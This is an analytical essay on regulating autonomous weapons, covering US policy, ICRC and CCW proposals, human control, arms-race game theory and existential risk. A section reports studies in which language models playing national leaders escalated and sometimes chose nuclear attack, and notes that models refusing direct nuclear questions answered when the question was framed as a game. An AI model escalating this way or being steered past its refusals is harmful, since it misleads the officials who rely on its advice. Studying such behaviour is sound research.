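The best-known national policy is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each strike. For example, an officer may have exercised enough judgment by sending a drone to destroy any radar it finds on an island where only the enemy has radars.

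Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development, and again before the armed forces field them. The officials consider, for example, whether the weapon will stop or ask for instructions if it can't finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended. Human-supervised weapons that protect bases and ships from very fast attacks are exempt. The deputy defence secretary can waive the approvals if there is an urgent military need.

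The Pentagon rewrote the directive in January 2023, and Sari (2026), in a paper on how autonomous weapons select targets, still cites that version. Congress has since passed one law requiring the Pentagon to report any change to the directive and another, in December 2024, requiring yearly reports until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. But the Pentagon can still rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress, and foreign civilians can't enforce it.

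### Bans, limits and guidance

In 2012, Human Rights Watch called for a treaty to ban fully autonomous weapons before armies had them. Many supporters of a ban believe a machine should not decide to kill a person, even if it makes fewer mistakes than a soldier. They also worry about the accountability gap and arms races.

A complete ban on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves would take away guns that many warships already use to detect and shoot down incoming missiles. A missile flying just above the waves may appear on radar little more than a minute before it hits, which leaves the crew no time to approve each burst of fire. These guns also pose little danger to civilians on the open sea.

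Most campaigners now ask for narrower rules. According to A News, Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict other autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a similar plan.

The ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot predict, and any that are designed or used to target people. It doubts that armies could lawfully use weapons that target people in realistic combat, because a machine would have to recognise when a soldier is wounded or trying to surrender. It also expects police forces and armed groups to acquire such weapons. The proposed wording covers any weapon triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person. Those words come from the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which also kill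 whoever sets them off.

Under the ICRC's plan, the remaining autonomous weapons could attack only military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. These do not become civilian objects within hours, as a bus can. A bus that carries soldiers in the morning is a lawful target while it does so, but by the afternoon it may be full of schoolchildren, and a drone launched in between could not easily detect the change.

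This rule would have settled the legality of the Zaporizhzhia strike much sooner. A petrol station is never a military objective by nature, so sending an autonomous drone to attack one would be unlawful even if army trucks had been filling up there. Prosecutors would not have to reconstruct what the attackers knew about the station. The rule would help less when a drone launched at army trucks mistakes a propane tank for a truck, because its user chose a permitted target. To reduce that risk, the ICRC proposes limiting how long, where and how often such weapons may attack.

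Non-binding guidance is the least demanding option. The parties to the CCW endorsed eleven guiding principles in 2019, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons. In 2023 the United States published a political declaration on military AI, which more than 50 states have endorsed. States can agree on such texts quickly, and the texts may influence how armies train and test, but a state that ignores them breaks no law. SIPRI (2025) warned that states may be missing a chance to connect the talks on autonomous weapons with wider discussions of military AI.

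The elements that the expert group adopted in September 2026 are not binding either, but the group wrote them as possible parts of an instrument. The proposals lead to different results for the same weapon:

| Weapon | Complete ban | ICRC's plan | September 2026 elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles by itself | Illegal unless exempt | Legal within limits | Legal with human control |
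| Drone that searches an empty desert for enemy armour | Illegal | Legal within limits | Legal if users can anticipate its effects |
| Drone that searches for enemy soldiers | Illegal | Illegal | Legal if it can obey IHL |
| Drone sent to find a target at a petrol station | Illegal | Illegal | Depends on whether the station is a military objective and how predictable the drone is |

### What the experts agreed in September 2026

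The group adopted its elements by consensus late on 4 September, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired it, listed their main parts as a definition, the application of international humanitarian law with related prohibitions, human control, measures to reduce risk, and accountability.

The December draft defined an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. Just before the adoption, In den Bosch explained that the definition depends on what a system can do. The group had considered but not adopted definitions based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. A drone with an autonomous mode therefore seems to count even when a pilot is steering it.

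A weapon meets the definition if the people planning the attack give it only a category of target, such as "tanks", and it selects which ones to hit, but not if they have already determined the specific group of targets, such as a particular formation of vehicles. The Zaporizhzhia drone is a borderline case because Russia could say that its operator had already determined the group, which was that station's propane tanks.

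The prohibitions mostly repeat existing law. In the December draft, states could not use autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or are otherwise incapable of complying with IHL. Another provision prohibited use when the attacker cannot anticipate and limit the weapon's effects as IHL requires. This provision goes further than the others because it covers what people must know before launch. A commander would probably violate it by sending out a drone with no idea how it behaves near tall buildings, even without meaning to harm civilians.

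Under the December draft, a responsible chain of command would also oversee the weapon, and a human would assess the legal obligations. States would test weapons in realistic simulations, train operators, try to reduce bias in data and investigate incidents.

The adopted text leaves out some of these proposals. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening widely supported provisions. The text no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, or the predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability of weapons. It also refers only to international humanitarian law, where earlier versions referred to international law in general. This matters when police use such a weapon against protesters, because human rights law would normally govern that case.

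The removal of design and development from the text is probably the largest loss for anyone who wants rules in advance, because a rule on use applies when a soldier is about to launch a weapon that the state has already built and paid for. Under the December draft, states were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the 3 September session, includes In den Bosch's explanation that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounds like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the decision.

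The United States described its concern as technical. It wanted the text to state legal principles accurately and to mark clearly whatever was not yet law. That is reasonable when the negotiating states are parties to different treaties, but this approach also tends to remove anything that goes further than existing law.

### Why states dispute "meaningful human control"

The British organisation Article 36, named after the treaty provision, popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The phrase includes "meaningful" because a person can take part in an attack without controlling it in any useful sense. For example, an operator who had to approve 120 targets an hour would have 30 seconds for each, which is rarely enough time to check whether a family lives in the building.

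The number of human approvals is a poor test of control, because people may have more control while making fewer decisions. If a ship's crew switches on an automatic gun for ten minutes and the gun faces an empty stretch of sea, they approve none of its shots, yet they know fairly well what it will hit and can switch it off. It matters less how many shots people approve than whether they understand the weapon, know the place where it will operate and can stop it if circumstances change.

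The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control of an autonomous system in 2018. The system must respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and at least one person must understand both what it can do and their own responsibility for it. A drone that cannot detect children beside a fuel pump fails the first condition if their presence would have made the operator call off the attack.

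Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the group, proposes that only a human should be able to change a weapon's target and mission, and that somebody should be able to deactivate it. Governments disagree about how much human control the law should require. Russia agrees that human control is important but wants each state to choose the form of that control. Türkiye accepted the final text on the understanding that it does not require constant direct control in every phase of use.

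The position of the word "human" was contentious. On 1 September, Human Rights Watch asked for the word to modify both "judgment" and "control". By the end of the week, American and Turkish diplomats were using the phrase "control and human judgment". One could read that phrase as allowing software to provide some of the control, as long as a person exercises judgment at some point.

The argument over wording is also a military one, because armies want autonomous drones largely to get around jamming, which cuts the radio link to a pilot. A rule that somebody must always be able to intervene would require that link and so remove the main reason for buying the drone. Under the December draft, a weapon could instead carry a self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanism. A drone without an antenna, like the one in Zaporizhzhia, might meet that requirement if it switched itself off after ten minutes.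 The time limit would restrict how far the drone could stray, but nobody could stop it when a bus pulled up at the pump.

### The argument that existing law is enough

Russia argued against new rules at the September meeting. It holds that IHL applies fully to weapons that use AI, that nobody has given a convincing reason for additional preventive restrictions, and that these weapons can reduce the harm of war. Russia is right that IHL applies, and campaigners agree. A commander who launches a drone that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers already breaks the law, so a treaty repeating this would add little. A treaty that went further could prohibit attacks that are lawful today.

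In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), the American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman expect autonomy to arrive in small steps. An aircraft's computer might at first suggest targets, then rank them, and later fire unless the pilot objects within five seconds. It is hard to say when the aircraft becomes an autonomous weapon. Inspectors would also have difficulty enforcing a ban, because a legal drone and an illegal one might differ only in their software. They would rather have states develop standards gradually, starting with their own policies and explaining them to others.

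Other opponents have said for years that it is too early even to define these weapons. The September agreement weakens that objection. The United States itself praised the new definition, which it said had "long eluded us". But the December draft left room to change the definition and exclude some systems later, and India still warns against stigmatising fast-developing technology.

Enforcement is a more serious problem. If the Zaporizhzhia drone had carried an antenna, investigators would have had to work out whether anyone was using it at the time. A ban would probably work better against large systems that armies test and buy openly than against cheap drones whose makers can quickly change the software.

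Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that robots could obey the law better than soldiers do. A soldier at a checkpoint may have three seconds to decide whether an approaching car carries a bomb, and may shoot a family out of fear. A robot could hold its fire until the threat was clear, because losing a robot matters less than losing a soldier. Arkin also cites a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq, in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect. The UN General Assembly accepted in its December 2025 resolution that new technologies could help protect civilians in certain circumstances.

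Arkin's argument depends on how well the machines perform, and he has supported a moratorium until they do at least as well as humans. It is therefore an argument for testing weapons before deployment, much as Britain plans to authorise self-driving cars only if they drive as safely as a careful and competent person. A state that relies on his argument should welcome requirements of reliability and predictability, though the adopted elements no longer mention either.

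The claim that existing law is enough for autonomous weapons closely resembles the view that ordinary tort law is enough for robot gardeners. Both rely on general standards, such as feasible precautions or reasonable care, that can adapt to new machines. Courts work out what the standards in tort law mean, but they rarely hear cases about mistaken military attacks. The meaning of "feasible precautions" for an autonomous drone may therefore stay uncertain for decades, with each army using its own interpretation.

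Existing law would regulate autonomous weapons better if states carried it out more fully. If every party to Additional Protocol I reviewed its weapons and published a summary, other governments could see how each party interprets the rules. India's proposal is a small step toward this, because it would use the expert group to compare how states apply the agreed elements at home.

### The ban on blinding lasers

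Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons often point to blinding lasers, which states banned before any army had used them widely. In the early 1990s, several countries were developing lasers that could permanently blind soldiers. The ICRC gathered experts and campaigned against the weapons, and the United States dropped its opposition to a ban in 1995. That October, the parties to the CCW adopted Protocol IV, which prohibits the use and transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. It came into force in 1998, and more than 100 states have joined it.

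The Protocol on blinding laser weapons is a precedent against the objections that states must wait for evidence of harm and that existing general rules are enough. States agreed to it without waiting for thousands of soldiers to be blinded, even though general rules against unnecessary suffering already existed. They did so by consensus, in the same forum that now discusses autonomous weapons. China had offered a portable blinding laser for sale, and the US Army was working on one that fitted a rifle. Both countries later joined the Protocol.

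But armies gave up little by accepting the ban on blinding lasers. They could still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and could go on developing lasers that dazzle people temporarily. The Protocol does not cover blindness that results incidentally from legitimate uses. Armies also have plenty of other weapons for stopping a soldier, but they have few good substitutes for autonomy when their drones keep losing their radio link.

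Blinding is also a specific injury, whereas autonomy is a capability that almost any weapon could have. The Protocol's ban depends on what a laser's designers intended, but the expert group's definition of autonomous weapons covers anything that can find and attack a target alone. A ban on everything that fits this definition would be far broader than the laser ban. The ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people is closer to the laser ban because it would cover one especially disturbing use and leave armies free to use autonomous weapons in other ways.

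The 1995 ban on blinding lasers has become a less encouraging precedent for autonomous weapons. Armies did not yet depend on blinding lasers when they were banned, but Russia has already used autonomous drones in a city and Ukraine is testing its own. The CCW's record is also poor, since its parties last adopted a protocol in 2003, on clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

### The November 2026 conference

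By September, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with the experts' work. Beforehand, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. During the week, Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries expressing support for a treaty, while Khaama Press, drawing on Reuters, put the number at around 100. Russia, the United States and Israel opposed the proposal, so it failed for lack of consensus.

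Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of a *Guardian* report, describes Russia as delaying proceedings from the first day, while diplomats said the Americans were looking for a statement that everyone could accept. The report also names Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye as preferring a non-binding agreement. In September, France had said it could accept a mandate for negotiations but was willing to compromise. China, Iran and Ukraine supported a new protocol or were open to one.

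States at UN talks agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports. Delegations spent much of the last night debating the verb. Some objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts will also recommend the accord's legal form, which could be a binding protocol.

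The change of verb made the outcome acceptable to states that reject a treaty, but the mandate's subject may matter more. The instrument is to address how IHL applies to autonomous weapons and how states implement it, alongside other measures. This suits governments that think existing law is enough. A rule against targeting people would be harder to include because it would prohibit some attacks that IHL now allows. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity, while Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible.

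The disagreement looks different in the UN General Assembly in New York, where a majority can pass a resolution. *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), adopted that December, received 164 votes in favour and 6 against, with 7 abstentions. In October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. These votes show broad support, but Assembly resolutions do not oblige states to give up weapons, and voting for one commits a state to less than signing a treaty does.

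At the September meeting, Panama suggested exploring another route, Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of parties have a conference called on a new protocol. The 70 parties that backed negotiations are a majority, but a protocol would still need the agreement of the states taking part, so Russia could attend and block it.

States could also negotiate outside the CCW, through the General Assembly or on their own, as they did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. South Africa and India warn that parallel talks would divide international efforts, and Russia calls them counterproductive. Members of the mine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they feared a Russian attack.

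## Do autonomous weapons create systemic or existential risks?

The states that left the mine treaty feared a neighbour that had never joined it. Many people expect similar fears to lead more states to adopt autonomous weapons, with consequences far beyond any one strike. Petit's hypothesis depends on autonomous weapons having wider consequences of this kind, because he suggested that robots in war raise systemic and existential externalities.

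Campaigners often make four claims without separating them. They say that autonomous weapons will start an arms race and make wars more frequent, that machines could escalate a fight before anyone can stop it, that small groups could kill thousands of people cheaply, and that humans could lose control of armed machines or start a nuclear war by accident. These claims vary widely in how strong the evidence is and how bad the worst outcome could be.

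### Arms races

Two states can end up in an arms race even if both would prefer to avoid one. Suppose states A and B must each decide whether to deploy autonomous weapons, and each scores the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). A's score comes first.

| | B holds back | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A deploys** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A scores 4 by deploying and 3 by holding back. If B deploys, A scores 2 by deploying and 1 by holding back. The same goes for B, so deploying is better for each state whatever the other does. Both deploy and score 2, although each would have scored 3 if both had held back.

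Bob Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, made a similar argument in 2016. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) quotes him promising that the United States would not let machines make lethal decisions, except in areas like cyber warfare where events happen faster than humans can react. But he added that the country might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are" and would then have to decide how to compete.

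A treaty can change the choice if it penalizes deployment. Suppose inspectors detect every deployment and the other parties respond with sanctions worth 2 points.

| | B holds back | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **A deploys** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Now A does better by holding back whatever B does, because it scores 3 instead of 2 if B holds back and 1 instead of 0 if B deploys. Any penalty above 1 point would have this effect, but only if violators expect inspectors to catch them. If inspectors catch 40% of violations, the expected penalty is 0.8 points and both states deploy again. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) also stresses that arms control depends on verification. That dependence is a serious weakness for a treaty on autonomous weapons, since a legal drone and an illegal one may differ only in their software.

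States also face this choice repeatedly, which makes restraint easier. A state that breaks the bargain gains 1 point in the first year but loses 1 point in every later year if its rival responds by deploying. A patient government might therefore decide not to cheat, again provided that its rival would notice.

The best objection is that some governments may not prefer mutual restraint. Ukraine has far fewer people than Russia, so it may be better off if both armies have autonomous drones than if neither does. Even thorough inspections would not make a ban attractive to a government that thinks this way.

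The weapons have spread much as Altmann and Sauer predicted. They pointed out that a nuclear bomb needs ores and centrifuges, which other countries can watch for, while autonomy depends largely on software and parts from the civilian market. The laser sensors that self-driving cars use had fallen in price from five figures to a few hundred dollars. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey that counted at least 24 models of loitering munition in 16 countries. These drones circle until they find a target and then crash into it, though makers are often vague about how much the drones do without an operator. In *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* (2016), Sauer notes that more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers had signed the 2015 open letter warning of an arms race.

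An arms race can waste a lot of money without causing a war. The greater worry is that autonomous weapons might make governments more willing to fight.

### Would wars become more frequent?

Simmons-Edler and colleagues think autonomous weapons would create such risks. Voters turn against a war when their own soldiers die in it, so a government that sends machines loses less public support. A strong country could attack a weak one with little opposition at home. Two strong countries might start small clashes more readily, and some of those could escalate. A weak country that cannot kill the invader's soldiers on the battlefield might turn to terrorism instead.

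This argument applies even to accurate weapons. Simmons-Edler and colleagues assume that autonomous weapons obey basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than human soldiers would. Better weapons would make the problem worse, because they could replace more soldiers. If autonomous weapons halved the deaths in each war but tripled the number of wars, total deaths would rise by half.

Remote-controlled drones offer some evidence that countries use force more readily when their own soldiers are not at risk. The United States carried out hundreds of drone strikes in Pakistan, a country with which it was not at war, and it would hardly have sent ground troops on so many raids. But drones can also make a crisis easier to end. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike that he said might have killed 150 people and that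 he considered disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In wargames run by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, players were less inclined to escalate after losing a drone than after losing a crewed plane.

Cheap drones can also help a country defend itself, which should make invading it less attractive. The overall effect on the number of wars is therefore uncertain. Simmons-Edler and colleagues recommend keeping a significant number of human soldiers on the battlefield, partly so that aggressors still risk their own soldiers' lives. A defending country has good reason to reject this advice, since its soldiers did not choose the war.

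### Could machines escalate a fight by accident?

Altmann and Sauer distinguish the danger of an arms race from crisis instability, in which states have strong reasons to attack quickly, before they know what is happening. During the Cold War, a side that feared losing its missiles in a first strike felt pressure to launch them on warning, with 10 to 30 minutes to decide. Autonomous weapons could shorten some decisions to seconds. If a patrol drone mistakes a foreign drone's turn for an attack and fires, the other side's drones may fire back before either government knows about the incident.

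In a 2016 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, the former US Army Ranger Paul Scharre warned that a software fault could make every copy of a weapon repeat the same mistake until somebody intervened. He has also compared the danger from autonomous weapons to a stock market "flash crash", in which trading programs react to one another and prices collapse within minutes. Exchanges now halt trading when this happens, but nobody has the power to stop two hostile armies in the same way.

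The American Patriot air defence system made errors of this kind during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. On 23 March a battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew had only moments to decide. They fired and killed both airmen. On 2 April another battery tracked a ballistic missile that did not exist. In Scharre's account, its commander ordered the crew to ready the launchers, and the system, which was in automatic mode, fired and killed an American pilot. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the army had trained its crews to trust the software.

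These incidents did not start a wider conflict, because the battery killed people on its own side. The same error near a tense border could kill a rival's pilot. The incidents are poor evidence against full autonomy in particular, since people made the final decision in the Tornado case and still got it wrong.

In 2020, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, published a wargame about a crisis in East Asia between countries with many autonomous systems. Players switched their systems to autonomous mode to show resolve, and the machines' speed led to unintended escalation. RAND also suggested that unmanned forces might deter an enemy less well than soldiers, because sending machines shows less commitment. But this was one game among invited players. Leys, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, similarly constructs five scenarios of how autonomous weapons might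 affect a crisis between the United States and an adversary. Such scenarios can help find ways a crisis could go wrong, but they cannot show how often it would.

The strongest reason to doubt these risks is that armies don't want weapons that start fights by themselves. Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that the risk of machines attacking their own side gives commanders a reason to keep a person in charge. Russia and Ukraine have used enormous numbers of drones without a runaway exchange between machines. But they are already fighting a full-scale war, so their experience is weak evidence of what would happen in a crisis between countries at peace.

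### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have studied escalation by letting large language models, the technology behind chatbots, play national leaders. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues simulated eight imaginary nations over 14 days, with the same model playing all eight in each run. Each day every nation chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to nuclear attack. They tested five models in a neutral scenario, an invasion and a cyberattack, running each combination ten times. They did not tell the models that the world was simulated.

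All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated significantly over the two simulated weeks. Nuclear attacks were rare among the four models with safety training. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched one, while GPT-3.5 did so in 0.13% to 0.21% of its actions, depending on the scenario. In the neutral scenario, this came to an average of 1.2 nuclear attacks per simulation. The fifth model, a version of GPT-4 without safety training, chose nuclear attack about 7% of the time, once giving the reason "We have it! Let's use it."

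*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) simulates a more detailed contest between two nuclear powers, based loosely on the Cold War. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one to imitate accidents.

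At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. Full strategic war happened three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because the simulated accidents pushed GPT-5.2 into it. No model chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender, even when losing. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all of them, but it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game where a deadline made defeat certain.

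The rules of Payne's game probably explain some of this. Territory moved towards whichever side escalated further, and losing too much of it ended the game, so a model that refused to escalate against a more aggressive opponent would usually lose. The stakes were simulated, and no humans played under the same rules for comparison. However, Payne cites an earlier study in which language models were more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. He also accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and newer models have already replaced the ones he tested.

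Elbaum and Panter (2025) made the best practical objection in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. They used one small model to repeat part of the experiment by Rivera and colleagues. Asking the model to think about ways to de-escalate before acting cut its average escalation score by 57% and eliminated nuclear attacks. Reducing the randomness of its answers cut the score by 48%. They concluded that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security were premature.

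These results are encouraging if the person writing the instructions wants peace. But if fifty extra words can make a model much less aggressive, other words can probably make it more aggressive, and a general under pressure may choose those. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use, but all nine answered when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. Some recommended a strike far less often when prompted to reason in Japanese instead of English.

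*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, asked eight models about 151 situations, varying the country in charge and some of the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or attack between 8% and 23% of the time, and most of these choices were threats. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. The answers were also unstable. A model asked the same escalation question five times gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases.

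These experiments support a warning about AI models that advise officials more than one about autonomous weapons. Rivera and colleagues worry that officials may come to rely on a model's advice and act on it with little thought, which would be worse if the advice were unstable. None of the experiments involved a drone. The software in the Zaporizhzhia drone apparently recognised types of target, and nothing in the investigators' account suggests that it could reason about deterrence.

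### Cheap mass killing

In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2015 open letter, released the short film *Slaughterbots* with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In the film, swarms of palm-sized drones use face recognition to find people, including politicians and students, and kill them with a few grams of explosive.

Russell regards autonomous drones as potential weapons of mass destruction because one person could launch 10,000 of them. An army with 10,000 rifles needs 10,000 people to fire them, which limits who can commit a massacre and gives each of those people a chance to refuse. The drones could also be selective, killing only people of a certain age or appearance.

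Scharre replied a month later in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. He accepted that the components existed but doubted the scenario's assumptions that governments would mass-produce tiny drones for killing civilians, that terrorists would obtain them in bulk, and that nobody would have developed a defence. He noted that defences against small drones already existed and that even wire netting could stop them.

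Events since then have supported both sides. Armies in Ukraine have hung nets over roads, which stop some drones, but nobody can cover a whole city with them. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service used lorries to smuggle 117 small drones into Russia and attacked several airbases. President Zelensky said each drone had its own pilot. The agency needed about 18 months to plan the operation, which suggests a small group would struggle to copy it. But autonomous drones would remove the need for most of those pilots.

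Suppose a terrorist group spends $5 million on 10,000 drones at $500 each, and one drone in ten kills one person. The attack would kill about 1,000 people, making it one of the worst terrorist attacks in history. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed almost 3,000 people and cost about a tenth as much. But airlines made those attacks much harder to repeat by strengthening cockpit doors, and no equally simple precaution would protect a crowd in the street.

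A drone attack would become implausibly large well before it threatened humanity. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses "catastrophic" for risks that affect roughly 10% of the world's population but allow an eventual recovery. Killing that many people in the same way would take more than 8 billion drones and $4 trillion. A large state could do it with fewer drones if nobody defended themselves, but most states that could afford this already have nuclear weapons. The plausible danger is repeated massacres, particularly in countries that cannot pay for defences.

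### Loss of control

People use "loss of control" to mean different things. Sometimes they mean that a weapon goes wrong after launch, as the Zaporizhzhia drone apparently did when it failed to get round a building. This is dangerous for people nearby, but a drone with one warhead and a small battery can't do much more harm afterwards.

Other people have in mind a capable AI system that pursues aims nobody gave it and uses weapons to achieve them. The International Committee of the Red Cross came closer to this idea after the November 2026 conference, when it said that AI systems were showing a potential to act beyond the control of those who develop, test or use them, and that clear rules for autonomous weapons were urgently needed (ABC Color, 2026).

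The warning is reasonable, but an AI system would need more than drones to defeat humanity. People still build the drones, charge them and fit the explosives, so an AI system would also have to control factories and supply lines or persuade many people to help it. Grey and Segerie classify autonomous weapons as a risk of misuse, in which humans intend the harm, and treat AI systems with wrong goals as a separate category. The two risks could combine if one general-purpose system commanded a large part of an army.

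Autonomous weapons could also help a human ruler hold on to power, because they would not refuse orders as soldiers sometimes do. In August 1991, members of an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. Simmons-Edler and colleagues think that autonomous weapons could threaten representative government unless there are careful safeguards against tyrannical use. A dictatorship that nobody could ever remove would count as an existential catastrophe under Grey and Segerie's definition, because humanity would never recover its potential even though people survived. No existing army comes close to making this possible, since even the most automated ones depend on large numbers of people.

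In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, Thierer (2023) considers the fear that autonomous weapons or superintelligent AI could endanger humanity. He thinks continuous communication and cooperation among countries, developers and professional bodies will be essential to preventing such risks. Cooperation would help most with accidents, because governments share an interest in avoiding them, and less with a ruler who wants an army that cannot disobey.

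### Nuclear weapons

Autonomous systems could contribute to nuclear war even if no one lets a machine launch a missile. For example, underwater drones might one day track the submarines that carry a country's nuclear missiles. A government that expected to lose its submarines in a crisis might feel pressure to launch their missiles first. No navy has publicly shown that it can track submarines across an ocean with drones. Russia is also developing Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo that could carry a nuclear warhead thousands of kilometres.

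Automation could also mislead human decision-makers. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he didn't believe a real attack would begin with so few. Reflected sunlight had caused the satellites to register launches. An officer who trusted the system more might have passed on the warning.

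In December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The opponents were six states that have nuclear weapons (France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and three that do not (Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic).

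Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including four that voted against the resolution, have promised in one way or another to leave any decision on nuclear use to people. The resolution covered the whole system of command and communications, not only the decision to launch, and it described human control as a measure pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons. A nuclear power could object to either point while still wanting a human to decide. But a national promise is easier to withdraw than an international obligation, and outsiders cannot check whether a government keeps it.

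### Do autonomous weapons meet Petit's conditions?

Petit's existential externalities must be global, improbable, unpredictable and terminal, where "improbable" means that sensible people dismiss the effect as fiction.

| Possible effect | Global | Improbable | Unpredictable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race and more frequent wars | Possibly | No | No | No |
| Accidental escalation without nuclear weapons | No | No | Yes | No |
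| Massacres by small groups | No | Less so each year | Partly | No |
| Nuclear war that autonomous systems helped to cause | Yes | No | Yes | Possibly |
| Permanent rule by an AI system or a dictator with a machine army | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the sense of lost potential |

Only the last row meets all four conditions, and it has the least evidence. Nuclear war does not meet them all because no sensible person dismisses it as fiction. This seems to be a flaw in the definition, since a danger would stop qualifying as soon as people took it seriously. It makes more sense to ask only whether an effect would be global and terminal. By that test, nuclear war is borderline, because it would affect everyone but might leave survivors who could rebuild. Grey and Segerie list it among the catastrophic risks from which humanity could recover.

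Even then, most of the danger comes from nuclear weapons, and autonomous weapons would add to it by making nuclear war more likely. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year and autonomous weapons raise it to 1.1%. Over 50 years, the total chance would rise from about 39.5% to 42.5%. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show how a weapon that could never destroy humanity by itself might still matter a great deal to human survival.

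The systemic class fits much better, because an effect needs only one of its properties to qualify, such as being predictable or frequent. The spread of autonomous weapons was predictable, since researchers warned of it in 2015. If the weapons made wars more common, the harm would also be frequent and would lastingly reduce the well-being of people living through those wars.

Petit's example of an existential harm from these weapons is a permanent state of war. Simmons-Edler and colleagues fear something similar, because they think the deaths of an aggressor's soldiers keep endless war politically impossible. But decades of war can ruin a country without ending humanity, so this example too is closer to Petit's systemic class unless the war spreads across the world. His definition of existential harm also covers acts that destroy the ethical foundations of society. Someone who believes a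 machine must never decide to kill a person could therefore put autonomous weapons in the existential class, however few people they killed.

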